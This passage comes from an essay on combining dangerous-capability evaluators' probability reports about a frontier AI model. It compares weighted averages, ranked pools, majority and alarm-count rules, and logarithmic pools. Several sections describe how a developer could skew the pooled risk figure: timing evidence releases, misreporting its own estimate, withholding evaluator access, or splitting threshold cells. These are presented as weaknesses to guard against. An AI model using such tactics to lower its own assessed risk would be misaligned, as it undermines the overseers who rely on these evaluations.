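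Theorem 1 fixes the weights for one set of reports, but it doesn't prevent G's weight from changing when G's report changes. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi have a separate theorem for groups whose members' preferences can vary. It lets a person's weight depend on that person's own preferences but not on anyone else's. If pools of reports work the same way, a team could give G a weight of 2 for a moderate report and 1 for an extreme one without breaking the axiom. A team that wants to stop people from choosing weights after seeing the reports needs a separate rule.

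The weights can also depend on the age of a report. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show that if making every report older by the same amount leaves the pool unchanged, each weight must be a fixed value multiplied by a discount that compounds at a constant rate. If reports lose a fifth of their weight every month, a three-month-old report from E has a weight of 2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02, roughly the same as a new report from D. The team would have to date each report by its evidence rather than its publication, because the two dates can put reports in opposite orders, as they do for METR's two November assessments.

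### Why a single probability is not enough

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi call a pool rich if its reports do not all lie on one line. A pool for a single yes-or-no question is never rich, because every report has the form (p, 1 − p) and so lies on the same line segment. With only one line, the argument about crossing lines fails.

Their Example 3 shows what can go wrong. Three evaluators, x, y and z, give the following probabilities that a model has crossed a threshold, and the team pools them as shown. (The paper gives only the numbers, without this interpretation.)

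| x | y | z | x and y | y and z | x and z | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 7/16 |

Every pair's figure lies strictly between those of its members. However the panel is split in two, the figure for all three, 7/16, also lies strictly between the figures for the two parts, which are 1/4 and 1, 3/4 and 0, or 3/8 and 1/2. So the strict weighted averaging axiom holds. But no fixed weights produce these figures. The pool of x and y is halfway between them, so x and y need equal weights, and the same goes for y and z. Then x and z would also have equal weights and their pool would be 1/2, but it is 3/8, which requires x to have five thirds of z's weight.

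A team that pools this way treats x and z differently depending on who else is present, as did the team that wanted D and G to count equally. This would lead to a contradiction with three cells, but not with one probability, because the joint figure only has to stay between two numbers. For a single yes-or-no question, the axiom is a reason to reject pools that go outside the range of the sub-panels, but not a reason to prefer a weighted average to the many other pools that stay inside it. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, describe a similar limit on the classic argument for linear pooling, which rests on different axioms and requires more than four events. A yes-or-no question has exactly four, counting the certain event and the impossible one.

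With two thresholds and three cells, Theorem 1 can apply, but only if the evaluators' reports do not all lie on one line. The reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) would lie on one line, because each step from one to the next adds 0.1 to each of the two upper cells. The reports of D, E and G do not, because moving from D to E adds 0.15 to each of the two upper cells, while moving from D to G adds 0.05 to the middle cell and 0.35 to the top one.

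Adding the third cell, which splits "yes" into two parts, forces the team to average because it makes the requirement stronger. The team now has to respect agreement between sub-panels about every option whose value depends on how far above the lower threshold the model is. This is sensible when the two thresholds call for different safeguards, as CB-1 and CB-2 do. The pooled probability that the model is above the lower threshold is then also an average: D, E and G give 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80, and the pool gives 0.68. But if a developer has only one threshold and one possible response, splitting "yes" would be artificial, and the theorem would be a weak argument for averaging.

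### Majorities, medians and counts of alarms

Many panels would find it easier to vote than to report probabilities. Suppose that each evaluator either raises an alarm or stays silent, and that a rule turns these votes into a verdict on whether to treat the threshold as crossed. Since there is then only one comparison to make, sub-panel consistency means that when two disjoint sub-panels reach the same verdict, the joint panel must reach it too.

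Majority voting meets the agreement condition because if more than half of each sub-panel raises an alarm, so does more than half of the joint panel, and the same is true of silence. Any other fixed proportion also works, so a team could require alarms from two thirds of its evaluators, or from a quarter if it wanted to be cautious. Requiring only one alarm also meets the condition, although that rule belongs with the rankings in the next section.

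The median also respects agreement on a single probability. At least half of the figures in each sub-panel, and so in the joint panel, are no higher than the larger sub-panel median. Likewise, at least half are no lower than the smaller one. The joint median therefore stays between the two, though it can equal one of them. For example, the median of D's 0.40 and G's 0.80 is 0.60, E's figure is 0.70, and the median of all three is also 0.70. So the median satisfies the looser axiom, which allows one sub-panel to have no influence, but not the strict one.

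The median rule can fail once there are three cells. The medians of the three reports in each cell are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20, which sum to 0.90, so rescaling them to sum to one raises the middle cell to about 0.44. But the median of D and E for that cell is 0.425, and G's figure is 0.40. The joint panel would therefore accept a bet on the middle cell at a price of 0.43, though D and E's sub-panel would refuse it, and so would G. Theorem 1 implies that any rule other than a weighted average has problems of this kind if both sub-panels are always to have some influence.

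A rule that requires a fixed number of alarms fails even on one yes-or-no question. Suppose the team treats the threshold as crossed if at least two evaluators raise an alarm. Two groups of four evaluators examine the model, and one evaluator in each group raises an alarm, so each group's verdict is no. The combined panel of eight has two alarms, so its verdict is yes.

### When two reassuring verdicts should add up to an alarm

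Breaking the axiom is not reason enough to reject a counting rule. Suppose that evaluators make their errors independently, and that each raises an alarm for 20% of models that have crossed the threshold and 2% of those that have not. An alarm is then ten times as likely if the model has crossed, so it multiplies the odds of a crossing by ten. If the probability before testing was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, one alarm raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. A second raises them to 100 to 19, or 84%. A team that acts when a crossing is more likely than not would therefore act after two alarms but not after one.

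Silence matters much less with these figures, because evaluators usually stay silent whether or not the model is dangerous. Each silent evaluator multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.82. For any panel of two to ten such evaluators, "at least two alarms" is exactly the right rule, and it violates sub-panel consistency.

The violation comes from the initial 5%. Each sub-panel's alarm is too weak to overcome this initial doubt, but the merged panel combines the alarms and has to overcome the doubt only once. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010), in *Simplicity and likelihood*, gave up the combination axiom for this reason when modeling the choice between scientific theories. A simple theory may be more plausible given either of two databases alone, even though a complex theory fits each better. With both databases, the better fit can outweigh the preference for simplicity. Their formula adds a constant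 for each theory, which does not grow with the data, to the theory's total support from the observations. For a safety team, "this evaluator made a mistake" is often the simple theory, and it becomes less plausible when a second evaluator independently finds the same thing.

This kind of reasoning also casts doubt on rules based on proportions, which satisfy the axiom. Suppose independent evaluators are each right 80% of the time, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. Each alarm multiplies the odds that it has by four and each silence divides them by four, so the combined effect depends only on the margin, the number of alarms minus the number of silences. Two alarms from three evaluators multiply the odds by four. Twenty alarms from thirty multiply them by four to the tenth power, more than a million, although the proportion is the same. List (2004), in *On the significance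 of the absolute margin*, analysed this result for juries and argued that a special majority should require a fixed margin rather than a fixed proportion. A required margin of two breaks sub-panel consistency just as a required count of two alarms does, because two sub-panels that each have a margin of one can reach it together.

List also found that the conclusion about margins may not hold if jurors are more reliable in one direction than the other. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities probably are, because poor elicitation can make a capable model fail. This supports counting the evaluators who report a dangerous capability and giving less weight to those who don't, as long as false alarms are rare.

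The weighted average cannot reproduce any of this accumulation. If E and G each report 34%, every weighted average of their reports is 34%. A result from Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi helps explain why. They show that, for a rich pool, the strict axiom is equivalent to behaving like Bayesian conditioning on a set of mutually exclusive events. Applied to a panel, this means that the pool combines the reports as though exactly one evaluator had the right report and the weights were proportional to each evaluator's chance of being that one. A second evaluator who agrees with the first therefore adds nothing, whereas two separate pieces of evidence can both be true and reinforce each other.

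The right combined probability therefore depends on what evidence the reports summarise. If E and G have discussed all the tests and each still arrives at 34%, there is no further evidence to add, and 34% is a sensible answer. If each started at 5% and moved to 34% after seeing one alarming result that the other has not seen, the answer should be 84%. The reports are the same in both cases, so a team that receives only the numbers cannot tell which case it is in.

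Two pieces of evidence can also support one conclusion separately and a different one together. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a common disease that can cause either of two symptoms but very rarely both, and a rare disease that becomes the likelier explanation when both are present. Each symptom alone suggests the common disease. CB-2 has the same structure because it requires both technical skill and strategic judgement. E may find the skill and assume that the judgement is missing, while G finds the judgement and assumes that the skill is missing. Both will then report that the model is probably below the threshold, even though their combined findings show that it may well be above it.

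Billot and colleagues admit two further exceptions to their axiom. One arises when someone estimates how often a coin lands heads and uses that estimate to predict several future tosses. Suppose one database contains only heads and another, equally large, only tails. Someone going by the observed frequencies would predict two heads from the next two tosses using the first database and two tails using the second, and in both cases would give one head and one tail a probability of zero. In the combined data, heads and tails are equally frequent, so the same method gives that mixed result a probability of one half. An evaluator makes the same kind of prediction when they measure how often a model succeeds at a single step and calculate from this how far it would get through a long task. The team would do better to combine the success rates and repeat the calculation than to average the final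 probabilities.

The other exception is learning the weights from the same data. A team does this if it trusts E more after G reproduces E's results. E's weight then depends on whether G is on the panel, which Theorem 1 rules out. But it would be strange to ignore a successful replication to keep the weights fixed.

A team that breaks the axiom for one of these reasons must collect its evidence carefully. Under majority voting, if a biology group and a chemistry group with no members in common both reach a verdict of no, a manager who hears only the two verdicts knows that the full panel would have too. Under a rule of two alarms, the manager doesn't know this, because each group may have one alarm that it didn't report. The rule is safe only if every individual alarm reaches the people who apply it and the developer cannot keep two worried evaluators apart by assigning them to different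 groups.

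## Ranking evaluators as well as weighting them

The strict weighted averaging axiom gives every evaluator some influence on every panel. A safety team might prefer to use the developer's report only when no outside body has reported on the model. Such a rule breaks the strict axiom but satisfies a weaker one, which Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show leads to ranks as well as weights.

### When one sub-panel may count for nothing

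The weighted averaging axiom keeps the equation of the strict version but lets λ, one sub-panel's share of the influence, take any value from 0 to 1, including 0 and 1. The joint report must still lie on the segment between the reports of the two disjoint sub-panels, but it may now equal one of them. Sub-panel consistency weakens in the same way. If one sub-panel strictly prefers an option and the other is indifferent, the joint panel may now be indifferent too.

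By Theorem 2, a "strongly rich" pool (a condition explained below) satisfies this axiom exactly when the evaluators can be given a fixed ranking, with ties allowed, and fixed positive weights so that every panel's pooled report is the weighted average of the reports from its highest-ranked evaluators. This is the ranked weighted pool. If all evaluators share one rank, it is the weighted linear pool. If no two share a rank, it is a strict hierarchy, which copies the report of the highest-ranked evaluator present, so the weights have no effect.

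Suppose the team places E and G above D. E and G have both reported, so the team sets D's report aside. They have equal weights, so the pool is halfway between their reports, at (0.25, 0.45, 0.30). If the team instead places G alone at the top, the pool is G's report, whatever D and E found. If G abstains, the team uses the reports from the next rank.

| Ranking | All three report | G abstains |
|---|---|---|
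| One shared rank | (0.32, 0.43, 0.25) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) |
| E and G above D | (0.25, 0.45, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) |
| G above D and E | (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) |
| G above E, E above D | (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) |

The weights are still 1 for D and 2 each for E and G. G's absence matters most in the third row, where the probability of the highest cell falls from 0.40 to 0.15. With one shared rank it falls only from 0.25 to 0.15.

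The two axioms differ when the top rank is indifferent. The pool of E and G gives the highest cell a probability of exactly 0.30, so the pair is indifferent to a bet on that cell at a price of 0.30. D, who gives it 0.05, would refuse the bet. In a weighted linear pool, D's objection would turn the panel against the bet, however small D's weight. In the ranked pool the panel stays indifferent, so a lower-ranked evaluator cannot even break a tie. Exact ties are rare, so this alone matters little to a team. The team could also let D decide whenever E and G are exactly balanced, but then no single set of probabilities would describe the panel's preferences.

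### What strong richness requires

A pool is strongly rich if every evaluator has two others such that the three reports do not lie on one line, and pooling the evaluator with either of the others gives a result different from both members' reports. The second condition means that all three share a rank, so each rank needs at least three evaluators, and a team with two ranks needs at least six. No strict hierarchy qualifies, and neither do D, E and G once the team ranks one above another. The ranked pool still satisfies the axiom in these cases, but Theorem 2 no longer guarantees that every rule satisfying the axiom is a ranked pool.

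We can check this directly for three evaluators whose reports form a triangle. Suppose D overrules E, E overrules G, and G overrules D. The pool of D and E is then D's report, so the pool of all three must lie on the side of the triangle between D and G. By the same reasoning, it must also lie on the side between E and D and on the side between G and E. No point is on all three sides, so the axiom rules out this cycle. The other inconsistent arrangements fail in similar ways.

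On a single yes-or-no question, evaluators can overrule each other in a circle and still satisfy the axiom. D, E and G give probabilities of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80 that the model is above the lower threshold. If they overrule each other in the same circle, a joint figure of 0.70 satisfies the axiom for every way of dividing the panel, although no ranking describes the rule. Adding an evaluator whose report lies off the line containing the other three reports is not enough to prevent this. If that evaluator outranks the other three, they can still overrule each other in a circle whenever the top evaluator is absent. Theorem 2 therefore needs a stronger condition than Theorem 1.

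The axiom also requires D and G to share a rank if E shares a rank with both. A team therefore cannot ignore D whenever G reports, on the grounds that G can check D's claims, and still average D with E and E with G. When all three report, this team would ignore D and get (0.25, 0.45, 0.30). But the panel also divides into D and E, whose pool is (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), and G, whose report is (0.20, 0.40, 0.40). The point on the segment between those two with 0.30 in the highest cell is (0.28, 0.42, 0.30), so the team's result is off the segment.

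### The parallel with choosing from a menu

Economists use the same formula to describe choices. In Duncan Luce's 1959 model, a person chooses each item on a menu with a probability proportional to a fixed weight. An evaluator's share of the pool corresponds to an item's chance of being chosen. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, point out that this model cannot describe Alice, who never chooses soda when wine is available but sometimes chooses soda over beer. Soda would need a weight of zero for her never to choose it over wine, and then she could not choose it over beer either.

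Echenique and Saito's two-stage Luce rule first removes every item that another item on the menu dominates, then chooses among the rest in proportion to their weights. Removing a dominated item from the menu changes nothing, just as dropping D from the panel changes nothing when E and G outrank D. But Echenique and Saito do not require dominance to come from a ranking. For example, Alice sometimes chooses beer over wine and soda over beer, although wine dominates soda. Her preferences are structured like the tempting arrangement above, with wine as G, beer as E and soda as D. The version of the rule that Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi derive from the weighted averaging axiom uses a ranking, so it cannot describe her choices.

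*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) derives the ranked version from Luce's Choice Axiom. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing an item from a large menu equals the probability of choosing something from a smaller menu within it that contains the item, multiplied by the probability of choosing the item from the smaller menu. Luce also assumed that every item has some chance of being chosen over every other. Without that assumption, the axiom allows exactly those rules that divide the probability among a menu's highest-ranked items according to fixed weights.

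They also show how ranks can arise from weights. Each item gets a weight of e^(u/λ + α), where u measures its quality, α is a separate bias towards it and λ is the amount of noise in the choice. As λ shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the items with the highest u, and α determines how it is divided among them. A ranked pool is therefore the limit of weighted linear pools with increasingly unequal weights. If E and G each have ten times D's weight, the weighted pool gives the highest cell about 0.288. At a hundred times D's weight, it gives 0.299, compared with 0.30 in the ranked pool.

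So a team can come very close to a ranked pool and still satisfy the strict axiom. The remaining difference matters most when the top-ranked evaluators consider something impossible. If E and G gave the highest cell a probability of zero and D gave it 0.50, the ranked pool would give zero. A weighted pool with weights of 100 for E, 100 for G and 1 for D would give about 0.0025, which may be enough to justify another test if the possible harm is catastrophic.

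### Ranks as conditional probabilities

Under the strict axiom, a rich pool behaves as though exactly one evaluator's report were right, and each evaluator's probability of being right were proportional to its weight. If G alone holds the top rank, the pool behaves as though G's report were certainly right, so the probability that D's or E's is right is zero. If G abstains, the team needs the probability that E's report is right given that either D's or E's is, but the usual formula for conditional probability would divide zero by zero.

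A conditional probability system avoids this division. It specifies a separate distribution for each panel, even one that had no chance of containing the right report, and requires these distributions to be consistent with one another. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that a strongly rich pool satisfies the weighted averaging axiom if and only if it comes from such a system. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* traces the idea of treating conditional probability as basic to John Maynard Keynes in 1921, and its first formal treatments to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s.

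Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, start from the version that Alfréd Rényi proposed in 1955, in which a chain rule links the distributions. Under this rule, an evaluator's share of a large panel equals their share of a smaller panel within it, multiplied by the smaller panel's joint share of the large panel. With G at the top and D and E below, D's share of the full panel is 0, the joint share of D and E is also 0, and D's share of that pair is one third. The chain rule holds because 0 = 0 × 1/3, but it would also hold if D's share of the pair were nine tenths.

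While G keeps reporting, nobody can tell from the pooled results how the team would weigh D against E. Theorem 2 fixes the weights only within each rank, and multiplying both D's and E's weights by 50 would not change any pool. A team should therefore write down its lower-ranked weights before G abstains.

The same theory connects the two extremes of Theorem 2. Yang and Brandenburger build their choice rules by mixing simpler ones that always pick a single item from each menu, as a strict hierarchy does. Suppose a team draws a strict hierarchy at random, filling the top place with D, E or G with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and each later place from those who remain, in proportion to the same weights. Averaged over many draws, the report of the highest evaluator present is the weighted linear pool, for the full panel and every subset of it. If the team draws only hierarchies that respect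 the ranks, the same average is a ranked pool.

### Layers in voting rules

In 1975 H. Peyton Young found a similar structure in voting rules that choose winners from voters' rankings of the candidates. Under his consistency condition, if two separate groups of voters have at least one winner in common, the combined electorate must elect exactly the candidates that both groups elect. A consistent rule that also treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must be a scoring rule or a composite scoring rule. A scoring rule awards a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. A composite scoring rule uses a second scoring rule to break ties in the first, a third to break ties in the second, and so on. Adding a continuity condition leaves only the simple scoring rules.

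Young's layers are successive ways of counting the same ballots, and every voter takes part in each. In a ranked pool, by contrast, the layers are groups of evaluators, and a lower group matters only if everyone above it is absent. Young's condition also has a strict part: if one group ties two candidates and the other elects only one of them, the combined electorate must elect that one. A lower layer is therefore useful for breaking ties. Under the weighted averaging axiom, which drops the strict part, D does not have this tie-breaking role.

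Continuity in Young's theorem means that if one group of voters elects a single winner, that candidate also wins when enough copies of the group join any other group. A ranked pool has no comparable property. If G gave the highest cell 0.40 and a hundred laboratories ranked below G each gave it 0.90, the pool would still give it 0.40.

### Continuity removes the ranks

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi use a different kind of continuity, which concerns small changes in an evaluator. Suppose a list of numbers describes each evaluator, including its days of access to the model, the size of its testing team and its report. A pool is continuous if replacing one evaluator with another whose numbers are almost the same changes the result only slightly. The list has to include the report because two laboratories of nearly equal quality can reach very different conclusions, and swapping one for the other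 should then change the result.

If a strongly rich pool satisfies the weighted averaging axiom and is continuous, its weights vary continuously and every evaluator shares a rank with all sufficiently similar evaluators (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 covers sets of possible evaluators with no gaps, meaning that every mixture of two possible descriptions also describes a possible evaluator. For these sets, ordinary richness is enough and continuity leaves only one rank, so the pool is a weighted linear pool with continuous weights.

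For example, suppose a team ranks evaluators with at least ten days of access above those with fewer. G has had twenty days and E nine, so the pool is G's report and the highest cell gets 0.40. E then gets a tenth day, finds nothing new and submits the same report. E now shares G's rank, and with equal weights the pool gives the highest cell 0.30, a quarter less than before. If the team had instead weighted each evaluator by days of access, the highest cell's probability would have fallen only from 0.338 to 0.333.

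If a team's evaluators differ by degrees, the team must therefore choose between continuity and hierarchy. Theorem 3 still allows ranks where there is a real gap between evaluators. For instance, an evaluator either has or has not tested a version of the model without safeguards, so a team could base ranks on that difference without creating a jump. A cutoff in skill, effort or independence is harder to defend because these vary by degrees, and two evaluators just either side of the cutoff would deserve nearly the same say.

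Hierarchies are easier to administer, however. If one committee hears D and E, another hears G, and a manager averages the two committees' reports equally, the result is (0.30, 0.425, 0.275) instead of (0.32, 0.43, 0.25). To get the right answer, the manager also needs to know that the first committee has a total weight of 3 and the second a weight of 2. In a strict hierarchy, each committee can forward the report of its highest-ranked member, and the manager takes the higher-ranked of the two. Economists call a related property path independence, which means that choosing from each of two smaller menus and then between those two choices gives the same result as choosing from the combined menu. Ehud Kalai and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1980 that a rule for choosing averages cannot be both path independent and continuous, and Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi extend their conclusion to the weaker weighted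 averaging axiom. Under that axiom, a continuous rule must give every item on the menu some influence.

### The any-alarm rule and weights that depend on reports

Under the any-alarm rule, a team adopts the highest probability any evaluator reports. On a single yes-or-no question, this satisfies the weighted averaging axiom because a joint panel's highest probability is always the higher of its two sub-panels' highest probabilities. For the lower threshold, the pooled probability is G's 0.80. The result looks like that of a strict hierarchy with G first, E second and D last.

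But the team never chose that order. The any-alarm rule ranks evaluators by what they report, so if D found something alarming and reported 0.90, D would move to the top. Theorem 2 does not apply to this rule, because reports on one question always lie on a line and the pool therefore cannot be strongly rich. Whatever its rate of false alarms, the rule lets any evaluator take control by reporting the highest number, which is impossible when the team fixes the ranks in advance.

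The any-alarm rule is also continuous, so on a single question a team can have both continuity and a kind of hierarchy. This stops working with three cells. Suppose the team adopts the whole report of whoever gives the highest cell the most probability. If E reported (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) and G reported (0.20, 0.40, 0.40), a tiny change in either report could switch the team's probability for the lowest cell between 0.10 and 0.20.

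Taking the highest figure in each cell separately works even worse. For the original reports this gives 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, which rescale to about (0.40, 0.33, 0.27). The rule is meant to be cautious, but it gives the lowest cell more probability than the weighted average does. It also breaks the axiom. Applied to D and E alone, it gives the middle cell 0.38, and G gives that cell 0.40, but the joint figure is 0.33, which is lower than both.

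Under the any-alarm rule, D's influence depends on what the others report. D's 0.40 has no effect when E reports 0.70, but it would determine the result if the other report were 0.10. Theorem 6 of Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi rules out this dependence when both sub-panels must always have some influence, because it lets a person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences. The theorem requires the strict form of consistency for every combination of preferences it covers, so there are no ranks. It also assumes that everyone prefers one particular outcome to another, and excludes combinations in which all the preferences lie on one line. Its statement covers groups of at least four people, although one step of the proof uses five.

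The theorem assumes that a sub-panel's joint preference depends only on its own members' preferences. If the same holds for reports, then whenever E and G submit the same two reports, their pool must be the same, whatever D reported. Their relative weight therefore cannot depend on D's report. This rules out the common practice of discarding the report farthest from the rest, since which report is farthest depends on the others.

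A team could still add some caution by giving more weight to evaluators who are more concerned. For example, it could set each evaluator's weight equal to the probability they assign to the highest cell, as long as nobody reports zero. D, E and G would then have weights of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, and the pooled probability of the highest cell would be 0.31 instead of 0.25. This method satisfies the strict axiom and never ignores anyone. It rewards exaggeration, but less than the any-alarm rule does, because an evaluator who exaggerates still shares influence with the others.

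### When a team should rank its evaluators

Ranking evaluators makes most sense when one has seen everything another has seen. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), a reliable forecast makes the best use of some body of information, and a combined forecast should use at least as much information as the best-informed individual has. If G has studied all of D's results, run further tests and used all of this well, G's report already reflects D's evidence. Averaging the two reports would pull the answer towards a less informed opinion.

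But such complete overlap is unusual. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes two forecasters who have each seen a coin flip and each report 2/3. The best combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different ones. A ranked pool and a weighted average both give 2/3 in either case. They differ when the flips point in opposite directions. If the second flip had halved the odds instead of doubling them, the second forecaster would have reported 1/3 and the best combined forecast would be 1/2. An equal average gives 1/2, while a ranked pool that places the first forecaster above the second gives 2/3.

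*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) argues that the best method in theory is to forecast from everything the forecasters collectively know, but the person combining the forecasts often has only their numbers, which usually contain much less information. A safety team can sometimes do better by giving G the test results, transcripts and methods of D and E before G reports. G's information would then include theirs, which would justify ranking G first. This requires D to hand over all of its evidence and G to have the time and skill to examine what it receives.

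Ranking evaluators by access can also give the opposite order from ranking them by independence. The developer, D, usually has the most access, so it would rank first by access but last by independence. Anthropic in effect ranked by access when it relied on its staff's experience over formal tests. A team that compromises by giving every evaluator the same rank has to choose weights again.

The case for independence is partly about incentives. Suppose D believes that the highest cell deserves 0.40 but reports 0. With weights of 1, 2 and 2, this lowers the pool from 0.32 to 0.24. If E and G outrank D, the false report does not change the pool. But the developer also decides who gets access to the model, and ranks give the developer more to gain from this power. With G above D and E, denying G access would lower the probability of the highest cell from 0.40 to 0.15, a larger effect than D could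 achieve by misreporting under fixed weights.

A team may also want direct demonstrations to outrank inferences. If E has watched the model complete a dangerous task and D infers from failed attempts that it cannot, E's observation should take priority. But this is a reason to rank evidence rather than organisations, since D may have the demonstration next time. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi allow the items in a pool to be pieces of evidence, so a team could rank every demonstration above every inference, whoever supplied it. The demonstration must still be of the capability specified in the threshold, not of a narrower proxy task.

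Relying on one evaluator also removes protection against that evaluator's mistakes. If a faulty test led G to overstate the highest cell by 0.20, the error would raise the weighted pool by 0.08, the pool of E and G by 0.10, and a pool with G alone at the top by 0.20. A top rank with several evaluators is safer, provided they don't share the fault. This is a practical reason for a condition like strong richness, which requires at least three evaluators in every rank.

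If higher-ranked evaluators have not seen all the evidence that lower-ranked ones have, very unequal weights are usually better than ranks, because they give nearly the same results in ordinary cases but still let a serious warning from a minor evaluator affect the result. A team that does use ranks should decide in advance what happens when the top rank is empty. The formula moves to the next rank, but if the missing evaluator was the only one independent of the developer, it would be safer to apply the stronger safeguards until that evaluator or another independent one has reported.

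## New evidence and linked questions

The weighted averaging axioms compare different panels while each evaluator's report stays the same. But reports change as test results come in, and a safety team usually asks its evaluators several related questions at once. Other axioms cover these cases by holding the panel fixed and letting the reports vary.

### Unanimity and event-wise independence

Unanimity preservation requires the pool to keep any report that every evaluator shares. This is hard to reject when the evaluators have all seen the same evidence, but it can understate the danger when each has evidence of their own. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, also describe a stronger version, which keeps any single probability that everyone shares, even if they disagree about everything else.

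Event-wise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities that the evaluators gave to that event. An event is a single cell or a combination of cells, such as "above the first threshold". If E moves some probability from the lowest cell to the middle one, the pooled probability of the highest cell must not change.

With at least three cells, only weighted averages (some weights may be zero) satisfy both unanimity and event-wise independence, as Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 and McConway in 1981. This is because cells can be merged into larger events. For example, D gives the middle cell 0.35 and the highest cell 0.05, and so gives 0.40 to the event "above the first threshold". Whatever the evaluators report, the pooled probability of that event must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of its two cells. Unanimity ensures that a cell gets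 zero if every evaluator gives it zero, so the pool must use the same formula for all events. A formula that gives the same answer whether the team adds probabilities before or after pooling, and never gives a negative result, must be a weighted average. With only two cells, merging them gives an event that is certain, so other rules, including the median, also satisfy both conditions.

Theorem 1 left open whether an evaluator's weight could depend on their report. Event-wise independence also rules this out. A team that weights evaluators by the probability they give to the highest cell breaks the axiom, since changing that probability changes their influence on every other cell. A team also can't give evaluators more weight on the cells they know best. Dietrich and List point out that the results might then not be probabilities. For example, taking E's 0.30 for the lowest cell, D's 0.35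 for the middle one and G's 0.40 for the highest gives a total of 1.05 rather than 1.

### Updating before or after pooling

External Bayesianity, which Madansky proposed in 1964, requires that updating every report on the same new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The weighted average does not meet this requirement. Suppose two equally weighted evaluators give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 that a model has crossed a threshold. Both then learn of a test result that is four times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not, which multiplies the odds by four.

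| | Weighted average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Update, then pool | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The average of the original reports is 0.30, and the evidence raises it to 0.63. If the evaluators update first, their reports rise to 0.80 and 0.31, and the average is 0.55.

Dietrich and List warn that such a gap lets whoever controls the evidence influence the combined figure through timing. A developer who wants a low figure should release this result before the evaluators report, so that the team arrives at 0.55 instead of 0.63. The developer should hold back reassuring evidence until after they report. A result that divided the odds by four would give 0.11 if the evaluators had it before they reported, but 0.10 if the team applied it to their average. The same strategy works for any two different reports on a yes-or-no question, because updating the average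 always moves it further in the direction of the evidence than averaging the updated reports does.

The logarithmic pool closes this gap. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each cell c and rescales the results:

f(A)(c) = k Π f(x)(c)^v(x),

where v(x) is evaluator x's share of the total weight and k makes the cells sum to one. On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. In the example the odds are 1 and 1/9, and their geometric mean is 1/3. The evidence raises this to 4/3, a probability of 0.57. If the evaluators update first, their odds are 4 and 4/9, and the geometric mean is again 4/3.

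Genest showed in 1984 that this works in general. New evidence multiplies everyone's probability for a cell by the same factor, before rescaling, and the geometric mean then contains that factor raised to the sum of the shares. The shares must therefore sum to exactly one, as *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) emphasises. If both exponents in the example were 1 instead of 1/2, the team would count the evidence twice when the evaluators updated first, and would get 0.64 instead of 0.31. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute external Bayesianity to pools with any exponents, but they consider only evidence that rules some cells out completely and leaves the others in proportion, whereas most test results only make some cells less likely.

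Some pools other than the logarithmic pool are also externally Bayesian. For example, the weights can depend on the evaluators' reports, as long as shared evidence does not change the weights. Dietrich and List think nobody has yet found fully compelling axioms that single out the logarithmic pool.

For D, E and G, with the usual weights, the logarithmic pool is (0.32, 0.46, 0.22), compared with (0.32, 0.43, 0.25) for the weighted average. The highest cell gets less because one very small probability sharply lowers a geometric mean. If one evaluator reports zero, the pooled probability is also zero, so each evaluator has a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because it lets each member of a group block outcomes they detest. For a safety team it is a danger, because D could rule out the highest cell alone.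 D could also have a large effect without reporting zero. If it lowered its probability for that cell from 0.05 to 0.0001 and moved the difference to the lowest cell, the highest cell's pooled probability would fall from 0.22 to 0.07 under the logarithmic pool, but only from 0.25 to 0.24 under the weighted average. Changing the formula is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys, 2026) proves that, on one measure of closeness, evaluators can benefit from misreporting under any continuous, externally Bayesian pool that treats evaluators alike and has three or more cells.

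The logarithmic pool also breaks event-wise independence, so its result depends on how the team divides the cells. Elkin and Pettigrew's example about rain also applies to thresholds. Two evaluators both give the lowest cell a probability of 1/2. One gives the middle cell 1/6 and the highest 1/3, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the lowest cell just over 0.51, more than either evaluator did. If the team merges the two upper cells before pooling, the lowest cell gets 0.50.

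The same thing happens with D, E and G. Their pooled probability of being above the first threshold falls from 0.69 to 0.68 when the team adds the second threshold. The effect is small here, but splitting the dangerous cells along lines on which evaluators disagree always makes the model look safer. A developer gains nothing by redrawing the cells if the pool is a weighted average.

### Why only a dictator satisfies every axiom

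With three or more cells, only a dictatorial pool, which always copies the same evaluator, satisfies unanimity, event-wise independence and external Bayesianity together. The first two conditions require a weighted average, and Madansky proved that a weighted average is externally Bayesian only if one evaluator has all the weight.

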